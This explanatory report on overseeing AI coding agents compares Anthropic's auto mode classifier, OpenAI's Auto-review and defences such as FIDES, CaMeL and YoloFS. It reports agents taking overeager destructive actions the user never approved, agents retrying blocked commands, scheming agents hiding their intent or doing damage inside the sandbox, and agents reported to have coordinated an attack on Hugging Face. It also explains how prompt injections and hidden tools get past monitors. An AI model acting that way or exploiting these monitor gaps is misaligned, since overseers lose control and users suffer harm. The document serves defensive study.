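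The classifier compares the action with a list of forbidden types, looks for exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to lift a block, and the approval normally covers one action.

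If the user writes "don't push", Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocks attempts to send code to a shared copy of the project until the user withdraws the instruction. However, the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic designed the classifier to block some harms, such as sending company secrets to an outsider, even if the user approves them. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

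To save time, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. It reasons through the case and decides again only if its first answer is to block. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and should look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the human prompts return. Twenty is a generous limit, because with a catch rate of 89% and independent errors, an agent that kept trying would have about a 90% chance of getting something harmful through before its twentieth refusal.

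### How Auto-review decides

Auto-review evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox, for example to access the network or change files elsewhere on the computer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it changes the reviewer but not the agent's limits.

The reviewer is another Codex agent. It sees the user's messages, the working agent's visible comments, the relevant commands and their results, and the exact request, but not the working agent's private reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does.

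So OpenAI's reviewer has more evidence than Anthropic's, but also more material that could mislead it. In the invoice case, it might see from the file contents that report.csv held raw rows, but it might also read the vendor's planted note and a comment from the hijacked agent that everything was in order.

The reviewer rates an action's risk from low to critical and the user's authorisation from unknown to high, and can add a written reason, according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026). An explicit request from the user can justify a risky action. If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may refuse it again.

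Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

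The snapshot measures convenience. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 unreviewed ones were harmful. Auto-review's 99% approval rate, like the 97% among Claude Code's users, doesn't give a catch rate.

### What the companies measured

To estimate catch rates, both companies needed actions they already knew to be harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
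| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds | 99.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, all kinds | 90.2% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94.3% |

The 99.3% covers attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. The lower figure, which Trębacz and colleagues give in a footnote, also covers other kinds, including destructive deletions and tampering with data. If those other kinds made up two fifths of the cases, Auto-review caught only about 77% of them. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

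Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are the only real ones in the table. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with revised instructions, but every revision did more harm than good.

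The classifier's second look reduces false alarms but also lets more overeager actions through. On real traffic from Anthropic's employees, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On the overeager actions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the quick check alone would catch about nine of them and refuse about 850 harmless actions. With the second look, the system would catch about eight and refuse about 40 harmless actions. A company that lets agents edit a website would accept that trade-off, but a hospital that lets them change patient records might not.

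With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 10%). One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic offers as evidence that auto mode is useful. False alarms alone would produce that figure if a typical Gusto session had about 26 actions.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

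Anthropic also looked for harm that had already happened, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

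The result agrees with the tester experiment, and it comes from real work. But the selection of sessions could produce such a gap by itself. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often like this if blocked attempts attract flags.

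Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so those who follow the advice do more of their dangerous work in manual mode. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there were.

The grading model could make the classifier's typical mistake of inferring consent that the user never gave. It would then record the resulting harm as something the user asked for, and that harm would not be counted in auto mode's 2.4%. People could check a sample of the grades, ideally without knowing which mode each session used.

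### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

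Part of that total comes from attacks that Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of that set too, the new version would have missed about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could study the new version might do better.

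Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to compare auto mode with Auto-review. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which planted instructions tried to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak data or commit fraud, and ran each ten times:

| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | With its automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
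| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero shows little about auto mode, because the Claude models had resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto-review had far more attacks to catch, and it prevented about 69% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is good evidence that the Claude models resist this type of attack, and of the two reviewers, it supports Auto-review better than auto mode.

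Ten runs of one scenario are also much less informative than ten different scenarios. Even with no successes in 72 independent scenarios, a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones would be plausible. The testers used their own browser connection, which left out safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI then tightened Auto-review's defaults on 5 August, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), so the Auto-review result may be out of date.

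Later that month, a security researcher got past auto mode with an attack outside the 72 scenarios. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that versions of the attack worked in three or four of five runs, and that every step looked reasonable by itself. Five runs are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they show that the zero result from those scenarios doesn't hold for every attack.

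Both companies have an interest in these results. Auto mode lets customers run agents for longer, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The comparison Anthropic paid for also made a competitor look worse, and OpenAI chose the tests for its own reviewer. But both published unflattering figures, including Anthropic's 17% miss rate, so bias is more likely in what they chose to measure and emphasise than in the figures themselves.

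### Independent tests

Results from outside the companies are much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests with a clear purpose but often a vague scope. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers that included some of a colleague's jobs.

The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through. In 51 of these cases, the action never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that stored the relevant records, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can inspect and reverse them later, but that works better for program code than for a file that controls live jobs.

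The classifier also performed poorly on the actions it did see. It blocked 27 of 91 unsafe actions (30%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32%), so a block did not indicate whether an action was unsafe. Some of the false alarms came from the agent retrying blocked commands. The poor result still makes sense, because a classifier that can't see whose job it is has little basis for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

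Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested an April version with a single agent model, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. The study is better evidence of where auto mode fails than of how often it fails in ordinary use.

A test from October examines harm that the command doesn't reveal. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first used 682 coding tasks with various dangers. Harm occurred in 19.7% of them with no approval system and 14.8% with auto mode. They then hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, much like the unseen setup.py script. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these tasks with no approval system and 62.7% with auto mode.

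Each hidden danger had a "safe twin", a task with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Like a person judging the auditor's payment table, the reviewer lacked the information that separates the two cases, because it isn't in the message.

Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore gave the reviewer more information. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an offline copy of the agent's workspace, then reports which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and changed nothing else, harm from hidden tools fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the system blocked only 2% of the safe twins.

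Caper's developers ran this test and built the hidden-tool tasks themselves, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. They also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, which may have made auto mode look better or worse than it is. And a trial run may not show what a program will do the next time it runs. But the comparison of the same reviewer with and without the recorded effects is convincing, because the twins leave little else that could explain the difference.

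### No guarantee

Willison distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because a model may judge the same thing differently on different occasions. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. OpenAI also doesn't expect automated reviewers ever to guarantee safety, and its testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused.

People offer no certainty either, and in the tester experiment they did far worse. That is a reason not to go back to routine approval prompts, but it doesn't answer Willison's objection, because he is comparing the reviewer with a sandbox.

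Companies that use the same classifier also share its blind spots, so an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them, whereas a trick that fools one human reviewer may fail with the next, who has different habits. However, the developer can correct the classifier for every company at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks, and this is faster than retraining a thousand human reviewers.

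### Weaknesses that the agent and its reviewer share

An agent and its automated reviewer often come from the same company and have similar training, so both may misinterpret the same request or treat the same planted text as true.

An automated reviewer with judgement similar to the agent's is likely to miss a larger share of harmful commands than ordinary catch rates suggest, because the agent has already filtered the messages. The agent usually will not propose a command it recognises as harmful, so the harmful commands that reach the reviewer are disproportionately ones the agent thought were fine, and the reviewer will tend to agree. Synthetic tests leave out this filtering because the tester chooses the harmful actions. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions and 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, which fits this explanation, though the two sets also contain different kinds of harm.

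A reviewer from another company might help. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested this on 116 programming problems, where one model wrote a solution and another could revise it:

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by the same model | After review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5's programs improved more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 did. But Claude was also the better programmer, so its different training may not be the reason. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it made good work worse. The reviewers were checking code, not deciding whether to permit an action, but the experiment suggests that a company shouldn't choose a weaker reviewer just because it was trained differently.

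Withholding information from a reviewer can also keep it from sharing the agent's mistakes. Auto mode's classifier never reads the web page that hijacked the agent, so the text planted there can't directly hijack the classifier too. This doesn't help when both misread what the user wrote.

### An agent that hides its intent

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically conceals its aims. Such a model could submit a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, 93% of all actions took place inside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends other monitoring, including checks on the model's written reasoning.

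Anthropic's partial answer is that its classifier ignores the agent's reasoning, so an agent gains nothing by hiding its motives if the action itself breaks a rule. A rule against sending out passwords applies whether the agent is careless or malicious. But an agent that knows the rules can look for harmful actions that break none of them. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the failures it had examples of.

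A human reviewer has the same difficulty with a harmless-looking request, so the warning doesn't favour going back to people.

### Where people and automated reviewers go wrong

Tiredness mainly affects people. An automated reviewer can apply the same effort every time, but more effort doesn't always reduce its misses. For example, taking a second look made auto mode more lenient. OpenAI reports that more powerful models are better at both recognising risk and working out what the user wants.

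Missing information limits both human and automated reviewers. Neither can tell what an unseen script does, however hard they concentrate. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer harmful proposals when they saw the agent's history, and Caper's reviewer improved when it saw a command's effects.

Users have an advantage over automated reviewers because they know what they meant. A better model can't fully remove this advantage, but users have it only if they read the approval prompt. Someone who asked to cancel "the stale jobs" may see at once that one of them belongs to a colleague, whereas a classifier has to guess what the user meant from a few words.

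Whether combining human and automated review helps or hurts depends on who makes the final decision. In the tester experiment, letting either reviewer stop a command would have added almost nothing to auto mode's catch rate. If people could instead overrule auto mode's refusals, and decided as they did in the experiment, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have stayed blocked. People would probably take more care over a rare prompt that came with a warning. Even so, a company that sends every refusal to a hurried user who can overrule it could lose most of the automated reviewer's protection.

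## Restricting the agent and saving human review for fewer decisions

An agent that has no way to send email can't leak a supplier list by email, even if it is persuasive and its reviewer is tired. The restriction works even if no human or machine judges a message correctly. It also stops the agent from doing legitimate work that requires email.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent can use, and the operating system enforces those limits whichever command the agent runs. Least privilege is the principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent has to read one folder of invoices and write one report, so it doesn't need the payroll files or the ability to make payments.

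Rules about particular tools are weaker, because an agent usually has several ways to do the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports, and in 77 of them a product restricted the agent's built-in file tools but not the ordinary commands that do the same job.

In 41 of the reports, a sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests and builds that the agent needed to run. Others let the agent delete the files it was working on, which is hard to prevent when it needs to edit them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had coordinated through a store of software packages that they needed for their work.

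Strict limits can also keep an agent from finishing ordinary work. In the same paper's test of 112 simple file tasks, Google's Gemini agent completed only 75%, mostly because its rules blocked files outside the project folder. Codex completed all of them, but whenever its sandbox blocked a command, it asked the user to let the command run outside, so the sandbox can't protect users who approve requests without reading them. In a separate test, Codex made the same request for commands that secretly destroyed files, and the prompt didn't mention the destruction.

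Standing permissions need similar limits. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends tying each permission to a specific command or resource and making it easy to revoke. It advises against blanket permissions for a whole type of operation. Many Claude Code users have granted one such permission, which lets the agent run any Python code.

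### Controlling where information can go

The invoice agent has to read vendors' notes and send email, so a sandbox can't take away either ability. Information-flow control restricts how the agent combines them.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a system called FIDES that labels every piece of data an agent handles. A label records whether the data came from a trusted source and who may read them. Anything the agent makes from several pieces of data inherits the strictest combination of their labels. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

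{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. Another permits an email if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

Applied naively, the first rule would block most of the invoice agent's work as soon as it opened a vendor's note. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planning model can pass the text along unread, and a second model, which has no tools, can answer questions about it. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a stricter system from Google DeepMind. Its planning model writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads anything untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler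 and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that untrusted data can then influence which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new branch.

For the invoices, the program would read them, add them up and email the totals to the auditor. A vendor's note couldn't add a step that copies the raw rows into the report, but it might still cause the second model to misread an amount, so the auditor could receive a false total. The labels also create a problem, because the totals come from rows the auditor isn't allowed to see and so inherit the same restriction. Somebody has to write an exception that lets the totals through but not the rows.

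The guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are right. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so their system doesn't stop a malicious user and gives much less protection against an agent with its own aims. But the rule about who may read what would still apply to both.

### What this protection costs

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on the AgentDojo tests, using GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded once the system enforced its rules. Without any attacks, the agents completed these shares of their tasks:

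| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance the ordinary agent lost under the rules, except in travel, where it had lost none. FIDES still completed only about half of the banking and chat tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules are meant to block such requests because they can't distinguish a genuine bill from an attacker's.

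CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on professional tasks that several agents shared. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen lose more performance, because it is hard to plan every click in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) preserved at most 57% of leading models' performance on such work.

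The protection also takes more computing. *CapLite* (2026), a study of small language models, reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. Three less strict defences completed roughly 6 to 12 percentage points more of the tasks under attack, but let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

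The protection can fail when agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a coordinating agent had a second agent fetch data about job applicants, then told a third to send a summary to a colleague. The summary included an instruction that had been planted in the data. The third agent treated it as part of its own instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending data and instructions through separate channels stopped every such attack in their tests.

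GPT-5.5 had resisted all 949 attacks in that set without protection, so the test can't show how much CaMeL adds for a model like that. The argument for using CaMeL anyway is that attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model.

### Fewer approvals for the same work

Comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one may exaggerate the cost, because many companies already make people approve the unprotected agent's actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft therefore count approvals as well. Their main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than k approvals:

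TCR@k = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (all tasks)

They ran AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and compared an agent that asks before every consequential action with agents that ask only when an action breaks a rule:

| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a rule requires it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
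| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues' study had no human participants. They assumed that a reviewer would approve whatever a legitimate task needed and stop every attack, which real reviewers often fail to do. They also note that the rules can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A model that misunderstands its task can make a serious mistake without breaking any rule.

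Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to vouch for information instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. Reading one email carefully is probably better than skimming ten approval requests. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, the agent will treat it as trusted in everything it does afterwards.

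### Changes that the user can undo

A company can tolerate more mistakes if it can reverse them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS also saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For instance, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. In one of these, a script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude considered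 normal for that kind of script.

A user could still have rejected the changes in those three cases, but no user took part, and someone skimming a summary might well have agreed with Claude. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

On the 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the number of prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without lowering Claude Code's success rate, which was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. The final review may be harder on large projects. In a speed test based on real work on Linux, the user would have had to accept changes to more than 100,000 files at once. That is too many to read, so the user would again depend on a summary.

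YoloFS covers only files, and it can't undo a password leak. A company can apply the same idea to some other actions, for example by holding outgoing email in a queue for an hour or scheduling payments for the next day. But the company can't take back an email once the auditor has opened it.

### Work that a computer can check exactly

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof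 the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The checking program's result did not depend on how persuasive the AI was or whether its intentions were honest. People still had to confirm that the statement at the end of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short.

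Something similar is possible for an agent's plans. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) take the program that CaMeL writes for a task and check every path through it before the agent does anything. One of their rules is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "always, on every path", so under this rule, whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. If some path breaks the rule, the checking program returns that path, and the agent can try to repair its plan. A rule can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing every security incident the agent opens. The method handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

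Exact checking requires an exact statement of what counts as correct, and most messages have none. No formula can determine whether a reply to an angry customer is fair or whether a database change is worth the risk. Even where a company can write rules, the rules may omit something the company cares about. For example, a program can confirm that invoice totals are right without establishing that the auditor should have them. Narrow answer formats allow more messages to be checked this way, but they rule out the varied text that makes agents useful.

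### Decisions worth a person's time

Suppose an action has a probability q of being harmful, the harm would cost L, and a reviewer would catch it with probability d. If the review itself costs c, and false alarms cost little, the review is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c

Suppose a minute of review costs $1, the reviewer catches half of harmful actions, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Reviewing a payment that could lose $100,000 then prevents $5 of losses on average. Reviewing a file edit that would take $10 to reverse prevents a twentieth of a cent. Reviewing the edits could also make the payments less safe, because the reviewer catches a smaller share of harmful actions as they tire.

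Under the formula, human review is more worthwhile for irreversible actions, where L is large. AWS suggests letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should sort the actions, because an attacker might get a language model to label a dangerous request as low-risk. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action. These suggestions seem sensible, but AWS offers no measurements to support them. AWS also suggests showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, which would give the agent a chance to persuade them.

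Reviewing plans is another good use of a person's time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, and one decision about a plan can settle many later ones. The user also knows better than anyone what the task is meant to achieve. But approving a plan is useful only if something prevents the agent from departing from it, as CaMeL's fixed program does.

Uncertain cases should also go to people. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. If its test rates held for 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful, a person would review about 17 messages, one of them harmful. At 33 seconds each, that would take about nine minutes, compared with nine hours to review all 1,000. The monitor would mistakenly block about 41 harmless messages and let about one harmful message through unreviewed. The tests used complete records,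 and a company with gaps in its records would have more unknowns.

### When to interrupt

The timing of checks also matters in a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed how eight people dealt with an agent's mistakes. The participants typically looked at the result, searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. A late check therefore leaves more steps to search and redo, while frequent checks waste time when nothing is wrong.

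If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − p^n. For an agent that gets 87.5% of steps right, the chance is 33% after three steps and 66% after eight. Zhou and colleagues' model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In one five-step example, the first two steps are the least reliable. Once the user has verified the first, the model schedules checks after the second and third, then none until the end.

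An experiment compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added about 4.5% when it came late.

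The study measured time rather than safety, and its model assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check. Participants also encountered an error in six of their seven tasks. If an agent's steps were 99.9% reliable, a schedule designed only to minimise time would hardly ever interrupt the user, even if the rare error deleted a database. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors to the model, such as money and risk, and studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

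### Second reviewers, delays, planted tests and audits

A company can make the remaining decisions more reliable by requiring two approvals. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a catch rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of about 8%. If two people with those rates decided independently and either could refuse, they would catch about 70% of harmful proposals (1 − 0.55²) and refuse about 16% of harmless ones. If both people missed the same harmful proposals, the second would not catch any more of them.

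Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, but in the laboratory research on rare targets, having two people search together didn't help. It is probably better for reviewers to decide without seeing each other's answers, because otherwise each may rely on the other to be careful. There seems to be no published experiment on pairs of people approving an agent's actions.

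There is even less evidence for delays, and no one appears to have measured how much they improve approvals of agents' actions. Persuasion seems to fade too slowly for an overnight wait to undo the effect of a bad argument, so the main benefit is time to check facts. A delay also gives the company time to cancel a payment if a later message looks suspicious.

Planted tests can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and the mammogram study used the same method. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers proposals with serious errors, which the system blocks before they can take effect. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse a proposal. If approval is a formality, the agent has more freedom in practice than the company's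 policy allows.

Such tests are better at exposing poor review than at proving excellent review. A reviewer who catches only half of harmful messages has about a one in a million chance of catching 20 planted ones in a row. But to be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 99%, a company would need about 300 planted messages without a miss. For 99.99%, which a company might want if one miss would be disastrous, it would need about 30,000. The planted messages would also have to resemble real attacks, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

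Audits recheck messages that reviewers have already approved. They come too late to stop the first harm, but an auditor can take more time and use information that the reviewer didn't have. If a company rechecks a random 5% of messages and an agent sends 20 harmful ones, the audit has about a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^20). If the agent sends only one harmful message, the chance is 5%. Random audits are therefore much better at finding repeated misconduct than a single theft, unless the company also rechecks every irreversible action.

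### The duty to oversee and the skill to do it

Companies may not be free to choose how much human review they use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the people overseeing these systems must stay alert to automation bias and be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

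The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk under the Act merely because it can delete files.

Human oversight is politically appealing because people want somebody to be responsible and able to say no. But a law can't make reviewers attentive by telling them to beware of automation bias. A company could employ a person to approve every decision and still have very little effective oversight.

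*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that oversight also weakens the skills it requires. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. An accountant who approves an agent's reconciliations for two years may forget the mistakes suppliers typically make, and a new employee may never learn them. If developers then train agents on the accountant's approvals, the training may reward poor work.

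This is a reasonable worry, but the evidence is indirect. The paper draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It doesn't track whether people who approve agents' actions get worse at it over the years.

Reserving human review for fewer decisions could make reviewers' loss of skill worse. A reviewer who sees only 17 difficult messages out of 1,000 tires less but also sees less of the routine work that would help them recognise something unusual. The paper recommends that employers deliberately preserve their reviewers' knowledge of the field. An accountant could reconcile one month's invoices by hand every quarter and compare the result with the agent's. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, but it also serves as an audit.

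### The invoice agent with these measures in place

Each measure deals with a different way for the invoice task to go wrong:

| What could go wrong | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads payroll files or makes a payment | Access only to the invoice folder and the report | Misuse of the invoices themselves |
| A vendor's note tells the agent to copy the raw rows | A fixed plan that untrusted text can't extend | A false amount in the note |
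| The agent attaches the raw rows by mistake | Labels that bar the auditor from reading them | A badly written exception for totals |
| The agent overwrites or deletes an invoice | Staged changes | Damage the user overlooks before accepting |
| A total is wrong | Recalculation by the accounting software | False invoices |
| The wording of the email hides bank details | A fixed template with checked totals | Any field the agent can still fill in freely |
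| The user tells the agent to leak the rows | Approval by somebody in another department | Two people who work together |

The finance manager would approve the plan at the start, including the auditor's address and the rule that only totals may leave the company. After that, the manager would see an email only if a total failed the recalculation, the record of a file's origins had a gap, or the recipient was new.

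Suppose the auditor then writes back that two totals look wrong and asks for the raw rows. The request could be genuine, or could come from someone who has broken into the auditor's email. The labels would block the rows in either case, and a computer has no specification for deciding whether to make an exception. The manager can phone the auditor to check, and has time to do so because the agent hasn't interrupted them 200 times that day.
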